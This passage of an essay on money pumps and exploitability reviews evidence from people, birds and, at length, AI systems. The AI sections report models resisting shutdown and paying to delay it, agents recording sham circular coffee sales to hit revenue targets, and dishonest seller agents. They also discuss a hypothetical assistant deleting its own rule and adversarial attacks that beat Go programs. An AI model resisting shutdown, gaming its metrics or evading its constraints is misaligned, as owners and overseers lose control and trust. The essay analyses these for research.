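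The lesson can carry over to choices where people have no money to lose. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people who had been through a money pump also became more consistent about imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results just by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples.

These experiments are good evidence that being exploited can lead people to correct their mistakes, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The loss came within minutes of the mistake, its cause was obvious, and in Chu and Chu's experiment the participants couldn't refuse to trade. The 2007 result also suggests that people may not need to suffer the loss if somebody explains the problem. This gives some support to Omohundro's idea that an agent could find and fix such faults by inspecting itself, although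 the two students who refused to change had heard the explanation too.

It is less clear that people learned to be consistent in general. In both later studies, they mainly priced long shots lower, including those outside the usual pairs, so the correction was broader than a rule about one trick. But someone could learn not to overprice long shots and still have cyclic preferences between jobs.

### A market without a pump

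Loomes and colleagues point out that people seldom meet an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick, and that they protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring doorstep offers. So they tested whether people would learn the same lesson in an ordinary market. Students bought and sold bets in groups of five or seven. The safer bet gave an 81% chance of £4, and the long shot a 19% chance of £18. Each auction ran for six rounds, and after every round the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets.

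| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet, but named a higher selling price for the long shot | 49 of 175 | 42 of 175 |
| Chose the long shot, but named a higher selling price for the safe bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safe bet, but would pay more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, but would pay more for the safe bet | 10 | 12 |
| Average gap between selling and buying prices for the long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |

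The market greatly reduced the gap between buying and selling prices, but the total number of reversals rose slightly. One reason may be that people lose out in an auction only when a mistake leads to a bad trade. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who offers £5 for it. If the market price is £4, they buy it and regret it. If the price is £2.50, they get a bargain, and if it is £6, they don't buy, so neither outcome gives them a reason to lower their offer. Yet students whose prices were close to the market price, who should have had the most to learn from it, reversed about as often as the rest.

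The students chose between the bets only once. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating the choice would have helped, because people tend to choose more cautiously with practice, which would have produced more reversals of the usual kind. A more serious limitation is that nobody played the bets between rounds, so the students got used to trading long shots without experiencing the losses.

### What a reversal costs

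A preference reversal costs very little when nobody is exploiting it. Suppose a bet is worth $3 to someone who says they won't sell it for less than $4. In a typical experiment, the experimenter makes a random offer between nothing and $9.99. The mistake matters only if the offer falls between $3 and $4, which happens about one time in ten and costs 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is 5 cents. If the experimenter pays out on only one decision in 18, the expected loss falls to about a quarter of a cent. But a person who will pay $4 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $3 loses a dollar each time they repeat these trades.

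Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, discusses Glenn Harrison's estimate that reversals in one experiment cost people 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision counted. Harrison concluded that they had hardly any reason to think harder. Braga replies that nobody can observe what a bet is really worth to someone, so the true cost could be several times higher. Even then it would be well under a dollar. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1971 that rough methods of pricing may save effort and do nearly as well as careful ones, provided that the world "is not designed to take advantage of" them.

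Higher stakes might still make people more careful. When the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the psychologists' results in 1979, 56% of those who chose the safe bet reversed without real payments, and 70% did with them. Braga shows that this comparison is misleading, because real payments also led fewer people to choose the safe bet. As a share of all answers, these reversals fell slightly with real payments, from 29% to 26%. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyse existing experiments and find that when payments reward honest answers, people's behaviour fits stable preferences with some random error. If they are right, a trader can't rely on a person who reverses once to do it again, so that person is much harder to pump.

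There is less evidence from ordinary purchases. Braga describes a study in which Peter Bohm asked 26 students who wanted a used car to choose between an old Volvo and an old Opel, and to bid for both. Four bid the same for each, and the rest bid more for the car they had chosen. Bohm regarded the reliable Volvo as the safe bet and the Opel, with its red plush seats, as the long shot. Braga finds this comparison strained because the Opel's attraction wasn't a sum of money that could inflate its price. The students also had five days to think about a single pair of cars, which gave them a good chance to notice any conflict between their choice and their bids.

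### Six per cent of the grocery bill

Researchers can use shopping records to estimate how much a trader could take from people, without taking anything from them. The method assumes that a shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less prefers the one they bought. If they later buy the second basket when the first would have cost less, the two purchases conflict.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple example, which we can turn into fruit:

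| | Apple | Pear | One apple and two pears | Two apples and one pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1 | $2 | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| April | $2 | $1 | $4 | $5 (bought) |

A trader who starts with one apple and two pears could sell them to the shopper for $5 in March and buy the other basket for $4. In April he could sell that basket for $5 and buy back the first for $4. He would then have the fruit he started with and $2 more.

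Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define the *money pump index* as the trader's profit divided by what the shopper spent. Here it is $2/$10, or 20%. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

Σ pᵏ · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ · xᵏ,

where xᵏ is the basket bought at prices pᵏ, the dot means the cost of a basket at those prices, and the basket after the last one is the first one again.

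They applied it to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four supermarkets in a city in the American Midwest, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 had at least one conflict. The average index was about 6% of what a household spent in the periods concerned. The average food bill was $213 per period, so a conflict between two periods would be worth about $26 to a trader.

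The loss is a smaller share of the household's whole food bill than 6%, because a typical household had only two conflicting pairs out of a possible 325. If the pairs didn't overlap, a trader could have collected about $51 from a two-year bill of roughly $5,500, which is less than 1%.

Even this may exaggerate the inconsistency. The records give shelf prices, but some customers used coupons, and Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of the size coupons cause could account for every conflict they observed. Their test is biased towards this conclusion, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected this explanation in only about 5% of cases. A household without conflicts does not necessarily shop well, either. When they simulated 494 households that divided the same budgets at random, only three or four had any conflicts.

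Later work has changed how economists measure the losses. With 26 periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on that paper, prove that computing the average or median index over all cycles is impractical for large data sets. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most a trader could make from the whole record, which is at least the profit from any single cycle. It also includes profits from some shoppers whose purchases don't conflict, but who could have bought the same baskets for less in a different order.

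Lanier and colleagues also find that if prices and purchases keep following the same overall pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs will eventually make as much per period as one who can foresee every purchase. But he would still have to store groceries, deliver them, and persuade the household to buy from him instead of the supermarket, and $51 over two years would not be worth that effort.

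Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders would drive such shoppers out of the market. Even without a trader, the shopper in the example may have wasted $2, since buying the two baskets in the other order would have cost $8 instead of $10. Whether they did depends on why they bought each basket when they did. If they had guests in March who loved pears, they would not have wasted anything.

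### Cycles in foraging animals

Animals sometimes choose in cycles too. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite reported that gray jays taking raisins from tubes preferred one raisin near the entrance to two further in, and those two to three further in still, but didn't prefer the one to the three. Such behaviour may not be typical. According to Echenique and colleagues, most tests for conflicting purchases, including tests on capuchin monkeys, find relatively few.

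Natural selection might seem certain to remove a cycle that wasted food. But in 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that intransitive choices can maximise an animal's fitness, its expected success in leaving descendants. An invented example shows one way this could happen. A bird can get one raisin in one minute (A), two in three minutes (B), or three in five minutes (C). In a rich wood, it could otherwise find 0.6 raisins a minute, and in a poor wood only 0.2. Subtracting the food it gives up by spending time on each option leaves:

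| | Rich wood | Poor wood |
|---|---|---|
| A: one raisin, one minute | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B: two raisins, three minutes | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C: three raisins, five minutes | 0 | 2.0 |

Suppose B is found only in rich woods, and A and C occur together without B only in poor ones. The bird should then take A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle, but the bird gets as much food as it can every time. As with Maurice's holidays, the cycle disappears if we describe the options more fully, because three raisins in a poor wood are worth more to the bird than three raisins in a rich one.

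The bird could still lose food if someone put B in a poor wood. It would take A over B, as if it were in a rich wood, and get 0.6 raisins less than it could have. But in a rich wood, taking A instead of B gains it 0.2 raisins. The bird therefore does better to keep treating B as a sign of a rich wood unless more than a quarter of the places where it finds A and B together are poor woods.

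## Evidence from AI systems

Researchers can test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on thousands of choices, more than a biologist can offer a jay. We therefore know a good deal about how consistent these models' answers are, but much less about whether anyone profits when the answers conflict.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random. Smaller models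 had more cycles than the largest ones.

A utility function also predicted the larger models' choices better, and the value they gave to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. Nobody trains models by running money pumps on them, so these results fit Grace's suggestion that training can make an agent more coherent without one.

A cycle rate just under 1% may still be a lot. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes out of 500, so that rate would leave roughly 200,000 cycles. Many of them probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, so a trader could charge very little for each trade. An adversary with a copy of the model could look for cycles where a trader could charge more.

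The experiment also reveals little about completeness, because the models weren't allowed to answer "neither". Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, but someone with a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the egg and the album, would do the same. If GPT-4o were indifferent, $3,100 should be enough to make it take the money.

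In one respect, larger models looked more exploitable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months. The larger the model, the better its answers fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,300 in 18 months, worth $464 to it now, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. A year later, the $1,000 is available at once and the $1,300, still six months away, is worth only $813, so the agent now prefers the $1,000. A monopolist exploited a similar change in the bread consumer's preferences. The researchers asked only about delays starting now, so we don't know whether the models would change their minds a year later.

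### Several rankings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

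A model can fail the test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If its answers came from a single ranking plus independent noise, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, there is still no cycle, but its answers don't fit that description. Nearly every model failed on every task, including the factual ones, so the problem isn't specific to values.

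Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one for each answer. Cycles would then arise as they did on Bales's company board. On this account, the models behaved as if they had between one and about five rankings, depending on the task.

If they are right, a trader may not need a cycle. Suppose a model prefers Rome to the Alps in half of its conversations and the Alps to Rome in the other half, each time strongly enough to pay £1 to swap. Its average preferences contain no cycle. But a trader who starts a new conversation for each offer can swap the holidays back and forth, collecting £1 for every two offers on average. A person would remember having just paid for the opposite swap, but a model has access to earlier conversations only if its developer has provided it.

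How consistent AI systems appear depends heavily on the questions they are asked. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama models were mostly transitive. The only violations were in versions further trained as chat assistants, so such training may sometimes add inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that models' moral judgements often did not fit any single ranking.

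Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. No model preferred an investment that was both riskier and less profitable. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. This could reverse the choice when the model's original preference was slight, so a seller who chooses which options to offer might profit even from a model whose choices between pairs never form a cycle.

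Models can also be inconsistent about prices, like the students who chose one bet but priced the other higher. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, flat or hotel. They asked how much the person would pay for each option, and what change in price would make the person indifferent between two options. The answers conflicted persistently, so no single set of dollar values could explain them.

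Suppose a shopping assistant values flight A at $400 and flight B at $300, but treats A as only $40 better when it compares them directly. A broker can sell the assistant flight A for $400, take A back in exchange for B and $40, and then buy B back for $300. The assistant ends up with no ticket and has lost $60 of its user's money.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

The most direct test of exploitability concerns beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the recent daily returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. They asked each question in a separate session and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's odds. In one case the answers included:

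| Event | Probability | Trader's bet |
|---|---|---|
| A small fall | 40.00% | Buys a £1 ticket for 40.00p |
| A small rise or no change | 38.33% | Buys a £1 ticket for 38.33p |
| Either of these | 81.67% | Sells a £1 ticket for 81.67p |

The trader keeps 3.34p whatever the stock does. The bets cover £3 of tickets, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.1% of the total stake. Guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had also measured inconsistency by a trader's guaranteed profit, but checked only selected relations between forecasts.

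More accurate models were generally more coherent, but GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a remark to the question, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as exploitable. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one message, the model's incoherence almost disappeared.

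Nobody placed these bets, and a trader could profit only by asking the questions separately. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues, without experiments, that models which predict text can't avoid this weakness. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to rain, 40% to snow, and 0% to both. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will answer "no" to rain, "no" to snow, and "yes" to rain or snow. Goldstein argues that choosing actions this way also produces cycles. He allows that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation, which fits Andrews and Sarkar's result when they asked all the questions at once.

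Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. This seems a poor safeguard, because the AI might avoid the losses just by considering the offers together, and its developers might already have trained the weakness away.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried such training. The paper first explains why learning to predict text can produce inconsistent beliefs. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and each group tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts them well may give the claim a 60% probability in one style and 40% in the other. A trader can then pay the model 40p in one style for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and sell it back for 60p in the other. More data won't help, because the model is predicting the writers correctly.

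Dragonevskiy penalised models for the profit a simulated trader could make from them. This made the models about a hundred times less exploitable through inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation. But half the runs produced models whose answers were uninformative. A model can prevent the trader from profiting this way by giving every statement a probability of 50%, which is perfectly consistent but uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded well-founded confidence solved this problem without reducing accuracy. A larger model seemed coherent partly because it was nearly certain about most answers, whether or not that certainty was justified.

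Exploitation can therefore correct a model, as money pumps corrected the people in Chu and Chu's experiment, but a simulated trader had to be there to find the fault. Andrews (2026) reports a less adversarial remedy from a study in which models violated the axioms of choice less when they reasoned more before answering. Andrews also describes how Chadwick and colleagues constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025.

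### The "hot mess" theory

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. One group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence, because a single purpose is easier to name for an ant than for a university, regardless of which wastes more.

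Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into a consistent part and a part that varied from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that varies. Some invented figures show how this share can rise as a model improves:

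| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent error | 6 | 0.5 |
| Varying error | 4 | 1.5 |
| Total error | 10 | 2 |
| Varying share | 40% | 75% |

Hägele and colleagues found that the varying share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, larger versions had a smaller varying share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

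These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two papers measure different things. A model that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A never varies in its choices, but a money pump could reliably exploit it. Another model might make erratic arithmetic mistakes and still have transitive preferences. The results are a better argument against expecting an AI to pursue one goal steadily through a long task, which people also hope to learn about from the coherence argument.

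### Whether models act on their preferences

A trader can't profit from a preference unless the agent will give something up for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models chose between outcomes so consistently that a utility function predicted 94% of choices it hadn't been fitted to. They then had the models compete at writing essays and other tasks, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for an outcome the model liked 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. When a model was told directly to try hard, judges preferred its work 77% of the time.

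The models may give up other things to get what they prefer, such as money in a shop. But a trader who relied on their stated preferences might find that the models would do little to satisfy them.

### Shops and markets

For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office (*Project Vend*, 2025). The model was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money, and Anthropic says mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A second phase used newer models and added shops in New York and London. According to The Decoder, the business became profitable, but people could still manipulate the AI, which tended to be too friendly.

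The shop can sell a cube too cheaply without having cyclic preferences. If it pays $50 for a cube and a persuasive customer gets it for $20, the shop has lost $30 through bad judgement or weak bargaining. This would be a money pump if the shop then bought the same cube back for $50 and was ready to sell it for $20 again.

False information can cause losses too. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI agents in markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Agents based on GPT-5.1 were dishonest sellers by default and regularly offered deals on which the buyer should expect to lose. When the agents traded repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and buyers entered the market, but without instructions to care about others, the dishonesty became entrenched. Coherent preferences don't protect a buyer from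 such dishonesty, as Bales says of fraud in general.

Another case looks much more like a money pump. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran competing coffee businesses. Two GPT-6 Astra agents with revenue targets each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price. Each ended up with as much coffee as before and recorded $30,000 in revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused to take part because the trade had no economic substance.

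The agents traded the coffee in a circle, but their preferences may not have been circular. If an agent wants only recorded revenue, the swap is a very good deal for it. Any loss falls on the owners, who presumably wanted profitable businesses but chose a bad target for the agents. Making the agents more coherent might only make them pursue that target more thoroughly.

None of the reports on these market experiments describes a customer or rival profiting from an AI's cyclic preferences. The experiments weren't designed to look for this, so it may sometimes happen. But the employees who wanted cheap tungsten cubes could get them by persuading the AI, so they didn't need to look for a cycle in its preferences.

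### Weaknesses in Go programs

A weakness can also survive strong competition because no competitor has found it. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, learned largely by playing against itself, which ought to reveal its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it. They weren't good at Go, but they tricked KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

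A program that trains by playing against itself learns to handle the strategies it tries. If neither side tries a particular trick, neither loses to it, and the program gets no training signal to correct the weakness. Competition with other programs may not help either. Wang and colleagues found that the same attack, without further training, worked against other superhuman Go programs, so those programs had a similar weakness and apparently weren't exploiting it against one another.

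Even a known weakness can be hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a different type of neural network as one possible fix. The new program reached superhuman strength, but it learned more slowly and was weaker with the same amount of computation per move.

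These programs are exploitable in a different sense from the agent with cyclic preferences. In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In a two-player game like Go, an equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can take advantage of. Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time in rock–paper–scissors, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds on average, loses 30% and draws the rest. The player's preferences have no cycle, because they always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing. Against an opponent who picks at random, they would win as often as they lost on average, and might never discover their weakness.

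KataGo's blunders likewise don't come from inconsistent preferences. It misjudges the position, and making its preferences more coherent wouldn't help. But an agent's cyclic preferences could go unnoticed, as this flaw did, as long as no rival happened to make the offers that would complete the cycle.

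## Agents with forbidden acts or incomplete preferences

KataGo's weakness was unintended, but designers may knowingly build an exploitable agent if the feature that makes it exploitable is useful enough. A simple example of such a feature is an act-based constraint, a rule that forbids a kind of act whatever the consequences.

Suppose a firm's AI assistant may never sign a document in someone else's name, but otherwise does whatever saves the firm the most money. One day the manager is away, and a supplier is offering £10 off any order the manager signs that day. In the morning, a courier offers to collect the form that evening for £1, paid in advance. The rule allows the assistant to pay a courier, and a signed order would leave the firm £9 better off, so the assistant pays. When the courier returns, the assistant refuses to forge the signature, so the firm has spent £1 and gets no discount.

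If a courier who knows about the rule returns with a similar offer every working day, the firm loses about £250 a year. If such an offer comes up by chance once a year, the firm loses £1 a year. If an engineer charged £200 to fix the fault, the firm would recover the fee in about ten months in the first case and 200 years in the second.

The engineer doesn't have to remove the rule. If the assistant predicts its own refusal, it knows that the £1 would only buy a wasted trip, so it doesn't pay. Foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Rules are different because, as one contributor to the online discussion *What money pumps exist if any for deontologists* explains, a rule that simply makes an act unavailable puts the agent in the same position as one that has no rule but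 can't perform the act. Being unable to fly doesn't make people exploitable. But this argument works only if the agent also treats the act as unavailable when it plans, which the assistant failed to do in the morning.

### Ways round the rule

An agent with foresight may still spend money to get round its rule. The assistant could pay a clerk £5 to forge the signature, which would still leave the firm £5 better off. In the discussion, a contributor compares this to having a rule against hauling water and paying for deliveries instead. The person who pays for deliveries is buying a real service. But a supplier could also start demanding signatures he doesn't need, so that his clerk can collect £5 on every order. Another contributor thinks that, whether or not this counts as a money pump, it is worrying for the same reason, because an adversary can easily create situations in which the agent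 pays and nothing useful changes.

The designer could add a rule against paying others to perform the forbidden act. Sellers might then work through companies that hide what they do, and it is hard to write a rule that covers every such company without stopping the agent from trading at all.

The assistant might also delete the rule from its own code. That isn't forgery either, and without the rule it would save more money, so by its own standards it should delete it. A designer who wants the rule to last has to forbid this as well, or give the assistant no access to its code.

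A badly written rule can do more damage than the courier. If the assistant must keep its chance of ever committing forgery as low as possible, whatever else it has to give up, a crank can claim to have cursed it to forge a signature tomorrow and offer to lift the curse for a fee. The assistant can't be completely certain that he is lying, so it pays whatever he asks. Bales's AI with an infinite disvalue had a similar problem. One reply in the discussion is that people's actual rules make unstated exceptions for tiny probabilities.

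An agent can also make money by following a rule. If people know that it never lies, they may prefer to do business with it, and this could easily be worth more than the occasional lost sale. A publicly known rule can also hurt the agent, because someone who is known never to use violence is safer to threaten.

### Paying to avoid a question

Suppose an AI agent is selling a van for its owner and must answer every question truthfully. A buyer offers not to ask what the owner's lowest acceptable price is if the agent takes £50 off. A truthful answer would cost the owner £200, so the agent agrees. It seems to have paid £50 for nothing, since the buyer only refrained from asking a question.

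But an agent with perfectly coherent preferences might do the same. Suppose it dislikes lying as much as losing £1,000:

| What the agent does | Cost by its own standards |
|---|---|
| Pays the buyer not to ask | £50 |
| Hears the question and tells the truth | £200 |
| Hears the question and lies | £1,000 |

The van seller pays the £50 because that is the smallest loss available to it, so the payment doesn't prove that an agent is incoherent. The office assistant, by contrast, wasted its £1 because it got nothing it valued in return. Raising the stakes could show whether the seller has an absolute rule against lying or only a strong dislike of it. If telling the truth would cost £1,500, the seller will lie unless it has an absolute rule.

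Buyers may learn to threaten both agents with the question, and then both will keep losing £50. Making their preferences more coherent wouldn't prevent this, since one of them is coherent already.

### No preference about when to shut down

Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to solve a more serious problem, which is that an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Under certain conditions, such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but the slightest improvement to either prospect would end its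 indifference.

A preferential gap survives such improvements. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have no preference between any two *trajectories* of different lengths, where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation up to its shutdown. Suppose an agent writes legal summaries scored out of 10. If it will shut down on Friday either way, it prefers a score of 9 to 7. But it has no preference between shutting down on Wednesday with a 3 and shutting down on Friday with a 9. Raising the 9 to a 10 makes no difference. No improvement would give this agent a preference about when to shut down, whereas a large enough sum might persuade the owner of the wedding album to take the Fabergé egg instead.

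Agents usually can't choose when they shut down, but they may be able to change the odds. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that such gaps, together with other conditions, imply that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give an example in which an agent can spend time on a script that makes early shutdown less likely:

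| | Leaves shutdown alone | Writes the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown comes early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 9 | 7 |
| Expected score | 5.1 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would write the script. Thornley's agent instead compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. Writing the script lowers its score by two points at every shutdown time, so it does not interfere with shutdown.

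In principle, a trader could try the egg-and-album pump on this agent. He would offer to swap the agent's Wednesday shutdown with a score of 3 for a Friday shutdown, then offer to swap that for a Wednesday shutdown with a score of 2. Thornley's policy blocks this, because the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. The trader would also need control over when the agent shuts down, and usually only its owner has that.

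The agent is more likely to lose by missing gains. In the example, it gives up 0.4 points, or about 7% of its possible expected score. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and shows that they have no upper limit. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 99 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run, while one that picks at random collects 50 coins on average. Thorstad compares the random agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. That is a mistake for a taxpayer who wants to stay out of jail, but the random agent has no preference about how long it runs. Its owner may still care about losing an average of 49 coins.

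### Whether the gaps would last

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) expect agents to fill the gaps in their preferences by committing in advance to some swaps they would otherwise refuse. Wentworth and Lorell credit this argument to Soares. But an agent that compares whole plans can get the gains from such swaps without changing its preferences, as in the example of the committee that shared a pizza.

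Thornley adds that closing a gap helps only if some opportunities are more common than others. Suppose an agent can't compare A with B. Half the time, choosing B would let it reach an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would let it reach an improved B. Whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin, it misses an improvement half the time. If the first case occurs 60% of the time instead, always choosing B reduces the misses to 40%. Opportunities probably won't be balanced when the choice is between shutting down early and late, because an agent that keeps running can usually get more done. Training that rewards only results is therefore likely to teach it to prefer running longer.

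But people decide what the training rewards. Thornley points out that if preference gaps make AI easier to shut down, designers can choose to keep them, even when closing them would improve the agent's results. He admits that the usual training methods might make this difficult, but he doesn't think coherence arguments do.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether training could create such gaps. They gave four language models tasks with a choice of shutdown times, and reduced the reward for choosing a time the model had already chosen often. They then scored from 0 to 1 how evenly each model divided its choices between the times. After this training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, and once they had settled on a time they still nearly always chose the better piece of work. Ordinary training, which rewarded only the quality of the work, reduced one model's score from 0.23 to 0.03 and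 also lowered the others, which started at 0.12 or less. These results support both the view that ordinary training closes gaps and Thornley's view that designers can choose training that doesn't.

The gaps carried over only partly to choices like the one about the script, which the models hadn't met in training. The table shows how often they paid to make a later shutdown more likely:

| Model | Ordinary training | Training for gaps | Ordinary training, small gain | Training for gaps, small gain |
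|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The last two columns cover cases in which paying would raise the expected score only slightly. Random answering can't fully explain the change, because it would move the figures towards 50%, and two of them fell below that. But a model that still pays to delay shutdown two thirds of the time doesn't have the preferences Thornley wants.

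If training did succeed, the agent would have less reason to rewrite itself than the office assistant has. Giving itself a preference for running longer would take time or money from its task and only change when it shut down, which it doesn't care about. Wentworth worries that an agent might instead choose a plan when it is switched on, such as keeping people away from the shutdown button, and stick to it. Thornley replies that his proposal requires the agent both to have gaps in its preferences and to refuse to give up resources to change its shutdown time. Guarding a button would take resources, so the agent wouldn't do it.

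The agent could also build other agents without the same gaps in their preferences. A defender of Cullen and colleagues' paper concedes, in reply to a question, that the gaps alone don't rule this out. But the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would have the same gaps. The agent also wouldn't use extra resources to hide new agents from its owner just to avoid shutdown.

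Competition seems a greater threat to the gaps than money pumps or self-modification, because customers who compare only results will prefer an agent that gets about 8% more done.

### Whether the gaps are worth their cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent does work worth £100,000 a year and that having the gaps costs £7,000 of this. Without the gaps, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody will need to shut the agent down and that it will resist, causing £2 million of damage, so the expected loss is £20,000 a year. If the gaps reliably prevent resistance, they are worth having unless a trader takes more than another £13,000 a year from the agent.

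The calculation depends mainly on how likely the agent would be to resist shutdown without the gaps. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solving maths problems learned that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated resistance.

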